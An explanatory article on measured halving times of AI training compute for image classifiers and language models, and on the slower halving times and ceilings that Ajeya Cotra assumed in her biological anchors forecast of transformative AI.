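# How fast AI training becomes more efficient: measured halving times and the assumptions of the biological anchors report

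## What a halving time measures and why the biological anchors forecast needs one

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, but the number needed to reach a given level of skill falls as researchers find better network designs and training methods. This decline is called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually express its speed as a halving time, the time it takes for the number of operations needed to fall by half.

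Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated 9 months for image classifiers in 2022. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated about 8 months in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. All of these are shorter than the 2 to 3.5 years that Ajeya Cotra assumed in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her report forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable, and slower algorithmic progress makes that date later. Nobody has measured a halving time for transformative AI, because no such model has existed, so the shorter estimates do not by themselves show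 whether she was wrong.

### What stays fixed and what falls

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) regardless of the chip's type or price. To compare an old method with a new one, researchers pick a performance threshold and find how much training compute each method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. That accuracy was 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. For language models, the threshold is usually a value of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, or of perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, with lower values better for both.

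Most AI papers do the reverse and report a new best score, often without mentioning how much compute it took. Scores are hard to compare. As Hernandez and Brown point out, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes all but one in 500 of the errors, while the second removes not quite half. Translation scores and game ratings also have their own units, whereas the compute needed to reach a fixed threshold is always measured in FLOP.

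The halving time is the time better algorithms take to halve the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Some sources call it the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. It covers the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it afterwards. Ho and colleagues also exclude whatever developers do after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step, which can make a model much more capable.

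Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. It equals the compute that the reference year's algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million over those years, and the remaining factor of 25 comes from more efficient algorithms.

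### From halving times to yearly gains

If the halving time is T months and stays constant, then after m months a threshold takes 2^(−m/T) times the compute it took at the start. Over one year, efficiency therefore grows by a factor of

2^(12/T)

With T = 8 the exponent is 1.5, and the gain is 2.83 times a year.

| Halving time | Origin | Gain per year | Gain over ten years | Years to a tenfold gain |
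|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Estimated, language models | 2.83x | about 33,000x | 2.2 |
| 9 months | Estimated, image classifiers | 2.52x | about 10,000x | 2.5 |
| 16 months | Measured, image classifiers | 1.68x | 181x | 4.4 |
| 2 years | Cotra's fastest assumption | 1.41x | 32x | 6.6 |
| 3 years | Within Cotra's range | 1.26x | 10x | 10.0 |
| 3.5 years | Cotra's slowest assumption | 1.22x | 7.2x | 11.6 |

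The yearly gains do not look dramatically different. Compounding is what makes the disagreement matter: over ten years, an 8-month halving time yields a gain about a thousand times larger than a 2-year one. (The ten-year column is arithmetic, not a prediction. A constant rate for a decade is a strong assumption.)

Conversely, a total gain of G over m months implies a halving time of m divided by the base-2 logarithm of G. Hernandez and Brown's total gain was 44-fold over seven years, or about 5.5 doublings, for a halving time of 15 or 16 months. Other sources report gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Erdil and Besiroglu's rate at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, which again gives a halving time of 9 months.

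### Scaling laws and bootstrap intervals

Hernandez and Brown trained old and new image models themselves and counted the operations. For large models this gets expensive fast. The 8- and 9-month estimates rest instead on a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, training data or compute. Ho and colleagues start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

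L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β set how quickly. Epoch AI uses a central value of 0.34 for α, at which ten times as many parameters cut the model-size term to a little under half. Each further tenfold increase cuts it by the same factor, so further improvement takes steadily more compute but stays predictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, which links the loss to compute.

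A researcher can use a formula like this to work out how much larger an old kind of model would have to be to match a new one, without building it. Ho and colleagues add a time trend, so that a parameter or a piece of text counts for more in later years. They estimate this trend from the published results of a couple of hundred models and use it to calculate the halving time. This takes much less computing than retraining models, but the result depends on the formula being about right.

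The estimated halving time also depends on which models happen to be in the dataset. A bootstrap confidence interval measures how much. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others drop out. The researcher then refits the formula, records the halving time, and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the halving times form the 95% interval. If a few unusual models drive the result, the halving time varies widely between draws and the interval is wide.

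The language-model estimate has wide intervals. The 2024 preprint gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months. In the conference version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.5x to 64x per year. Resampling can still understate the uncertainty, because refitting the same formula a thousand times does not test whether the formula is right. Several models from one paper may also be near-copies of each other, so the dataset may hold less information than its size suggests. For this reason, Ho and colleagues keep at most three models per paper in their main analysis.

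### Algorithms, hardware prices and spending

Developers also get more effective compute by other routes. Chips deliver more operations per dollar than they used to, and companies spend more dollars. The three sources of growth multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Together, these gains would cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of roughly 480.

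The dollar price of training also falls for reasons other than better algorithms, so the rate at which it falls is not an algorithmic halving time. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DawnBench, a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60. Some of that 184-fold drop came from better algorithms, and the rest came from better chips, cheaper cloud rental and programmers who kept the chips busier.

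Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post looking back at Cotra's forecast, uses more recent figures of 3.6x a year for compute and 3.0x a year for algorithmic efficiency, which together make effective compute grow about 10.7x a year. The 3.6x covers longer training runs as well as spending and hardware prices.

### How the biological anchors forecast works

Cotra asked in which year a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model, one with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes the method as estimating the cost of training a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, then asking when somebody will be able to pay it. When he wrote, the cost was around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

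The forecast begins with the compute requirement under 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra proposed six hypotheses, called anchors, and gave each a probability of being correct.

| Anchor | What sets the compute requirement | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
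| Genome | Brain-scale processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-scale network, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

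The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumes no transformative AI this century.

Cotra gives most of the weight to the three neural network anchors, which also depend on a scaling law. She assumes a model that performs about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. She estimates its training data from a formula in which data grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so ten times the parameters need about six times the data. The estimate also depends on the horizon, which is how much experience the model must go through before feedback can show whether a change to it helped. With a longer horizon, each data point requires more computation. Moving from the short to the long horizon raises the median estimate of training computation by seven orders of magnitude, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest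 source of uncertainty.

All these numbers apply only to 2020 algorithms, but the forecast runs to 2100. Keeping them fixed would mean assuming that nobody improves a training method for eighty years. So Cotra gives each anchor a halving time, and its requirement shrinks at that rate until the total reduction from algorithmic progress nears a ceiling she sets for that anchor.

As the compute requirement shrinks, the budget for compute grows. In Epoch AI's summary of the report, the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The probability that a developer can afford to train a transformative model in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the amount of compute the developer can afford that year. Cotra's median was 2052, which she rounded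 to 2050.

Later forecasters often keep the requirement fixed and instead multiply the available compute by the efficiency gain, as Epoch AI's interactive model does. The comparison comes out the same, because dividing the requirement by the gain is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by it. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two other forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, adopted Cotra's method for setting the compute requirement, so the question affects more than her report.

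The halving time has a large effect on how quickly the gap between required and affordable compute shrinks. Falling prices, rising spending and algorithmic progress multiply together, so their doublings per year add up. Falling prices contribute 0.4 doublings a year and rising spending 0.5. A 3-year halving time adds 0.33, for a total of 1.23, which shrinks the gap tenfold every 2.7 years. An 8-month halving time adds 1.5 instead, for a total of 2.4, which shrinks it tenfold every 1.4 years. Algorithmic progress then makes up more than 60% of the total, up from about a quarter.

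These rates apply only until algorithmic progress reaches a ceiling. With an 8-month halving time, algorithms cut the compute requirement by three orders of magnitude in less than seven years. If an anchor's ceiling is three orders of magnitude, its requirement then stops falling, and only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets can make the training run affordable. Replacing Cotra's halving times while keeping her ceilings would therefore move the forecast date by less than the table of yearly gains suggests.

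## Retraining image models to AlexNet's accuracy: the 16-month estimate

The 16-month figure is the oldest of the three measured halving times. It also depends least on theory, because Hernandez and Brown retrained networks to AlexNet's accuracy instead of relying on a scaling law. But it covers one task at one level of accuracy, and it changes quite a lot depending on a few ordinary decisions about how to train the networks.

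### Counting the operations

Training runs through the same collection of labelled photographs many times. Researchers call one complete pass an epoch, and on ImageNet an epoch contains 1.28 million images. The compute a network needs to reach the threshold follows from three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

The FLOP per image depends on the network's design, and a software library can count it. The number of images is the same for every network. Only the number of epochs requires an experiment, so Hernandez and Brown trained each network and counted the epochs until its accuracy matched AlexNet's.

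AlexNet performs 0.77 billion operations to classify one image, and its training lasted 90 epochs. Training on an image costs about three times as much as classifying it, because after each guess the training program works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters. AlexNet's total is therefore

3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90 = 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, takes 0.39 billion operations per image and only 4 epochs, which comes to 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP. Dividing the first total by the second gives the 44-fold gain. (An earlier count, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, puts AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, mostly because it treats a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations instead of one. That choice cancels out when comparing two networks.)

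Hernandez and Brown compared 16 networks, including AlexNet. For most of them, they used ready-made versions from PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, with the settings its developers suggest. They did little tuning. They tried several other settings on ResNet-18, but the suggested ones worked best. EfficientNet's designers instead supplied the number of epochs from their own training, including a run with an unusually short warm-up phase.

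"AlexNet's accuracy" here means the 79.1% that a retrained copy reached. The original 2012 paper reported 83.0%. Part of the gap may come from the test, since Hernandez and Brown scored a single crop of each photograph and some of the original papers did not. The comparison between networks is still valid because all of them had to reach the same 79.1%.

### The successive efficiency leaders

Only six of the 16 networks were ever the most compute-efficient known way to reach the threshold. The publication dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records that accompanied the paper.

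| Network | Published | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
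| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet, but it learns so much faster that it needs less compute in total to reach the same accuracy. The two ShuffleNets need more epochs than GoogLeNet but still use less compute overall, because each epoch takes very little.

The other ten networks never held the record, though several were famous advances. ResNet-50, which ends up far more accurate than AlexNet, needs about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to reach 79.1%. VGG-11 needs 38% more than AlexNet itself. Researchers designed these networks for high final accuracy, not to reach a low accuracy with little compute.

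Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44x gain to sparsity (leaving out many of the connections inside a network), batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside it during training), residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), automated search for good designs, and choosing a network of the right size for the task. Their evidence for this list is fairly indirect. They ran a few experiments, such as shrinking ResNet-50, which made it 2.1 times as efficient at this threshold, but otherwise relied on what the networks' designers credited, and designers have a reason to stress what is new. Multiplying the separate gains also does not give the measured total. The inventors of batch normalisation reported a 14-fold saving at a higher accuracy, and multiplying that by GoogLeNet's 4.3x gives 60x, more than the measured 44x.

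Still, the list matters for forecasting because none of the five techniques works only on photographs. A gain from image-specific tricks would be weak evidence about other kinds of AI. Hernandez and Brown allow that the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks.

### From 44x to a halving time

AlexNet and EfficientNet appeared just under 84 months apart, so the 5.46 halvings in a 44-fold gain took 15.4 months each. A straight line through all six leaders, on a logarithmic scale, gives 15.8 months, which may be where the reported 16 comes from. (One table in the paper lists the period as six years. That would make the halving time 13 months, but the publication dates show that it was seven.)

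The progress is only roughly regular, and there are only six data points, though most researchers who saw the result found it surprisingly regular. The halving time was about 13 months up to GoogLeNet, 23 months from GoogLeNet to MobileNet, and 13 months from MobileNet to EfficientNet. Someone doing the same exercise in early 2017, before MobileNet came out, would have found no new record for two and a half years.

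### How much the training choices matter

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs, 0.3 points below its final accuracy. If its creators had stopped training there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated an efficiency gain of 30x instead of 44x. They saw no simple way to correct for this and reported it as a limitation.

The gain is also sensitive to EfficientNet's epoch count, which the paper measures in whole numbers. EfficientNet needs only 4 epochs, so one more would have cut the gain to about 35x.

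The learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the network, has a bigger effect. PyTorch's suggested schedule cuts it by a factor of ten after 30 epochs. With this schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the cut, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, while final accuracy hardly changed. For example, a network that needed 31 epochs before the change and 8 after it would measure as almost four times as efficient, with the same design.

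Neither schedule is clearly the right one. The smooth schedule is arguably fairer to the newer networks, because the abrupt one hid differences between them. A better schedule is also a kind of algorithmic progress. But the choice of schedule, which most users would consider minor, changed many of the measurements by more than the gap between ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet.

The halving time is sturdier than the total gain, because it depends on the gain's logarithm:

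| Total gain over the same seven years | Implied halving time |
|---|---|
| 44x (as measured) | 15.4 months |
| 35x (EfficientNet needs one more epoch) | 16.3 months |
| 30x (AlexNet stops at 62 epochs) | 17.1 months |
| 22x (half the measured gain) | 18.8 months |
| 11x (a quarter of the measured gain) | 24.3 months |

The last two rows are illustrations, because nobody has shown that the smoother schedule inflated the final 44x by that much. EfficientNet's number did not come from the PyTorch runs.

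There are also reasons to think that 44x is too low. Only AlexNet had its settings tuned for AlexNet's accuracy, so tuning the later networks for the same target could only make them look more efficient. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the original, so it probably learned faster. In May 2020 Hernandez pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody, himself included, had yet tried to minimise the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *#78*). He saw this as an advantage, because a number is harder to game when nobody is trying to improve it.

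Hernandez and Brown also leave out the compute used in failed attempts and in the search for a good design, counting only the final training run. This omission could matter a great deal for EfficientNet, whose designers used an automated search. OpenAI had earlier estimated that a different architecture search, which trained 12,800 small networks, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as training AlexNet. A developer can reuse a good design many times, so leaving out the search is reasonable when estimating the compute needed for the next training run, but less reasonable when estimating how much compute the progress itself required.

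### Other accuracies and other tasks

To see whether the 16 months was peculiar to one threshold, Hernandez and Brown made rougher estimates for five other comparisons.

| Task | Older model | Newer model | Gain | Period | Reported halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 92.9% accuracy | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer (base) | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
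| English–French translation, higher score | GNMT | Transformer (big) | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

The ResNet-50 comparison reassured the researchers most. They had worried that the halving time would depend heavily on the accuracy chosen, and were surprised that matching ResNet-50 gave 17 months, close to the 16 for AlexNet. The published numbers do not quite support the 17-month figure. A tenfold gain over four years works out to 14 months. The public list of records also gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold gain rather than the stated tenfold one (a teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day). A 23-fold gain over four years would mean a halving time of about 11 months. At least one of the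 figures must be wrong, so the close agreement between the two thresholds is weak evidence that the choice of accuracy matters little.

For translation, Hernandez and Brown used published compute figures rather than retraining models. The smaller version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched the older Seq2Seq system about a fifth of the way through. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, about 61 times what the Transformer had used by that point. But the Seq2Seq result came from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs were combined. OpenAI's count for what appears to be a single Seq2Seq run is about a fifth as large. Part of the 61x therefore came from no longer needing an ensemble, which is a real saving but one that a field can make only once.

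The game results are the weakest evidence. Each comes from one research group improving its own system over a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown distinguish them from a whole field's progress over several years. In the Dota comparison, OpenAI Five also used some of its compute to relearn the game, because the publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training. The rerun had to learn only the final version, and nobody knows how much of the 5x gain this explains.

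These results still have some value despite the short periods they cover. If AlphaZero's 8x gain in one year were followed by only another 3x over the next five, the total would be 24x in six years, about as much as image classification gained between 2012 and 2018. Ho and colleagues also cite a broader set of measurements, from a 2021 study by Dorner of AI systems that learn video games and simulated robot control by trial and error. The amount of practice these systems needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the threshold. Those halving times are for practice, not compute, but 16 months is near the slow end of the range.

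All these tasks also attracted heavy investment, and researchers agree that progress on them was large. Hernandez and Brown expect similar rates only on such tasks. Picking tasks on which AI has visibly improved probably biases the estimates towards fast progress.

### Progress before a capability exists

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless believe that their method understates algorithmic progress overall. It takes the first system to reach a performance threshold as the baseline and measures how much less compute later systems need to reach it. This leaves out the progress that made the threshold reachable. AlexNet, for example, has a gain of exactly 1x in their measurements, although it was the breakthrough that started the trend.

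Measuring AlexNet's own contribution would require finding out how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1%. That might be more compute than anyone could use. Similarly, Hernandez and Brown say that DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, might easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match it at Go. They suggest that a new capability might represent an efficiency gain of 100x or more that their method leaves out, and that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

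This argument applies directly to transformative AI, because any algorithmic progress towards it today comes before the capability exists, and the 16-month figure leaves out that kind of progress. But the factors of 100 and 1,000 are guesses, and converting them into halving times requires knowing how many years of research went into each breakthrough. For sufficiently bad older methods, such as trying every possible move, the factor becomes so large that it means little. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, and suggest fitting scaling laws to estimate the training runs that are too expensive to carry out.

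In the podcast interview, Hernandez agreed that the measured 25x gain up to 2018 was "more like a floor". AI researchers he had asked expected a gain closer to 10x than to 25x. A 10x gain over those six years would have meant a halving time of about 22 months, so the result should have led most of them to expect faster progress.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown call their estimate of effective compute, 300,000 times 25, more speculative than the rest of the paper. They use 25x rather than 44x because the compute figures end in 2018, when ShuffleNet v2 held the record.

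The multiplication combines figures from different tasks. The 25x gain was measured on image classification, but AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in the compute figures, learned to play Go. Hernandez and Brown use the product to estimate how much compute it would have taken to match the best systems of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters and data and some tuning but no new ideas. This assumes that the 25x gain also applies to game-playing and language. Because measured gains in those areas were faster, Hernandez and Brown consider 25x more likely to be too low than too high.

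OpenAI described the 300,000-fold growth in training compute as a steady trend, with compute doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) later examined 123 notable AI systems and found a doubling time of about 6 months between 2010 and 2022, which gives growth of about 1,000x in five years. It also found a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as systems on the main trend. The ratio between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero still holds, but much of it reflects a one-time jump in budgets. The 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute therefore compares two particular models and is a poor guide to how fast effective compute usually grows.

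### Extrapolation and later revisions

Hernandez and Brown decline to predict whether the efficiency trend will continue. The longest comparable record they found is in mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in industry, where commercial software became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Such a trend can therefore last for decades, but this is also the fastest progress they found in any related field, and the person who compiled the record ran a company that sells such software. Hernandez and Brown think the efficiency trend was probably helped by rising investment, with private funding for AI start-ups growing from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. They would take gains of only about 2x every five years as a sign that the trend had ended.

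OpenAI planned to track efficiency records in public and invited other researchers to submit theirs. Its tracker, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), last changed on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after the company set it up.

Cotra knew of the 16-month result when she chose her halving times in 2020, but it is no longer the standard estimate even for image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the halving time at 9 months. They attribute the difference partly to the low threshold and partly to modern software that helped the retrained copies of old networks. More recent forecasting work has tended to follow them. For progress in vision, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses their paper rather than the 2020 paper that gave the 16-month figure. Where the older figure still appears, as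 in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), it describes progress towards one fixed target in image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

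## The halving times assumed for each biological anchor

In her forecast, Cotra assumed a halving time longer than the 16-month figure for each of the six anchors, and she capped the total reduction by 2100 at two to five orders of magnitude.

| Anchor | Halving time | Ceiling (orders of magnitude) | Median FLOP, 2020 | Median FLOP, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | about 2 | 10^28 | 10^26 |
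| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | about 2 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | about 3 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | about 3 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | about 4 | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | about 5 | 10^41 | 10^36 |

Cotra assigned the six anchors a total probability of 90%, including 55 percentage points for the three with a 2-year halving time. Weighted by her probabilities, the average halving time is 2.4 years, or 29 months, about 1.8 times the ImageNet figure. Summaries often omit the lifetime anchor, which has a weight of only 5%. Epoch AI, for example, describes the assumption as efficiency doubling every 2 to 3 years.

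Algorithmic progress lowers an anchor's whole distribution of compute requirements, not only its median. For 2020, Cotra gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II. If that little compute were enough to train a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would already have trained one. That cut-off applies only to 2020 algorithms, so the distributions for later years can include smaller requirements.

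### A discrepancy in the short-horizon row

The short-horizon medians do not match their ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude. They fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29, which is a factor of 33, or 1.5 orders. The forecast's gradual leveling off near a ceiling cannot explain the difference, because the lifetime anchor has the same ceiling and a slower rate, and its median still falls by the full 2 orders.

A more likely explanation is rounding in the 2020 median. Cotra calculates the requirement of a neural network anchor as

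training compute = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's computation per subjective second (the time it needs to take in as much experience as a person does in one second), H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. Compute is therefore proportional to the horizon. The median horizon is 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor and 8.8 hours, about 1,000 times as long, for the medium-horizon one. Dividing the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 by 1,000 gives 3 × 10^31, and lowering that by two orders of magnitude gives 3 × 10^29, her figure for 2100.

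The long-horizon median also looks rounded, but upwards. Its horizon of about a year is roughly another 1,000 times longer, which gives 3 × 10^37 instead of 10^38. Epoch AI lists 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, as expected if the unrounded values lie about halfway between its figures and the published medians. If so, the short and long requirements are six orders of magnitude apart, not the seven that the published medians suggest.

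### The evidence behind the rates

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown. She took from them both the 16-month halving time for image classifiers and the 13-month doubling time for the speed of commercial mixed-integer programming software.

Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers problems such as scheduling and factoring large numbers. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail because Grace had written it largely before the boom in neural networks, most of its tasks are outside machine learning, and its results are hard to convert into the compute needed to solve a fixed problem. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and knew Grace's results. He believed they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

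Only one measured trend therefore came from modern machine learning. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, complained that Cotra had based the forecast on one paper about ImageNet classifiers. Cotra also used Grace and the programming software, but the complaint is close to correct.

### Why she lengthened them

Cotra thought that both sources might overstate the pace of progress towards a transformative model. They measure narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks, and large groups of researchers can work on those benchmarks directly. Nobody can do the same for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Its requirement can fall only as a by-product of other work, for example if a design that makes language models cheaper to train turns out to help here as well. (The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since Hernandez said that nobody had tried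 to minimise the compute for AlexNet's accuracy either.)

She also thought that halving the requirement might take progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control. As a made-up example, suppose each initially takes a third of the training compute, and the halving time is 16 months for vision and language but 36 months for motor control. Over the first four years, the total halves every 22 months on average. After twelve years, motor control accounts for 94% of the remaining compute, so the total falls only slightly faster than the compute for motor control.

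This argument works only if some sub-problems progress more slowly than the benchmarks. If the compute required for each of the three halves every 16 months, so does the total. Having more sub-problems could still slow progress by dividing the same researchers among them, but the size of that effect depends on the number of researchers.

Neither reason determines how much longer the halving times should be, and Cotra gives no formula. She says there is "massive room for judgment" and expects many readers to change her numbers, including some who would shorten the measured times instead of lengthening them.

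In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament and tries to reconstruct the adjustment. Hadshar guesses that the unadjusted range began at 14 months. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives Cotra's 24 months, and dividing Cotra's 36 months by the same factor gives 21. An unadjusted range of 14 to 21 months would make sense for someone who trusted Hernandez and Brown more than Grace.

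The reconstruction leaves out the lifetime anchor's halving time of 42 months, and other starting points fit about as well. Cotra's most common halving time, two years, is almost exactly the midpoint of Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months, so a forecaster who started from that midpoint would not need to lengthen it. Only the lifetime anchor's 42 months falls outside his range. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 16 months and Cotra's halving times comes from the two arguments and how much comes from Grace's slower domains.

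The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, made predictions that imply a halving time of 1.6 years for ImageNet classifiers between 2024 and 2030. Multiplying this by Hadshar's factor of 1.7 gives 2.7 years, well inside Cotra's range. The comparison is rough and doesn't independently support Cotra's numbers, because the forecast covers the same narrow task and the factor was inferred from those numbers.

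### How much confidence she had in the numbers

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the forecast's other three main components (the 2020 requirement, hardware prices and spending). When she released the report for comment in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and explained that she had concentrated on the structure of the forecast.

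Still, according to the passages that Hadshar quotes, she thought her hardware price forecasts were most likely to be mistaken, rather than her estimates of algorithmic progress, because specialists had published detailed hardware projections that she had not read. There was no comparable literature on algorithmic progress.

Cotra's uncertainty about the rates hardly affects the forecast, because she uses a single number for each halving time, while her compute requirement is a distribution many orders of magnitude wide. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that this makes the forecast overconfident and that such inputs should be distributions that change over time. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive forecasts, and readers can try their own rates in her spreadsheet, but neither option widens the probabilities in the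 main forecast.

### Why the anchors have different rates

Cotra decided against using a single halving time for all six anchors, though it would have been simpler, because an anchor with a low requirement implies that existing algorithms are already fairly good. That leaves less waste to remove, and removing it should be harder. Cotra uses the lifetime anchor as an example in the passage that Hadshar quotes.

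In the lifetime anchor, a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10^24 FLOP. Cotra first put the median for training a model 1,000 times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, then raised it to 10^28 by excluding implausibly low values. The limit on efficiency gains allows the median to fall to 10^26 FLOP, so even in 2100 the median training run would use 100 times as much computation as a human brain does in growing up.

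At the other extreme, Cotra's ceiling on the reduction from better algorithms is a factor of 100,000 for the evolution anchor. This anchor assumes that 2020 algorithms are about as inefficient as natural selection, which leaves far more room for improvement. Cotra saw fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, because populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. She did not lower the 2020 median to reflect these improvements, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation in other ways. Leaving them out is a reason to allow later algorithms a bigger reduction.

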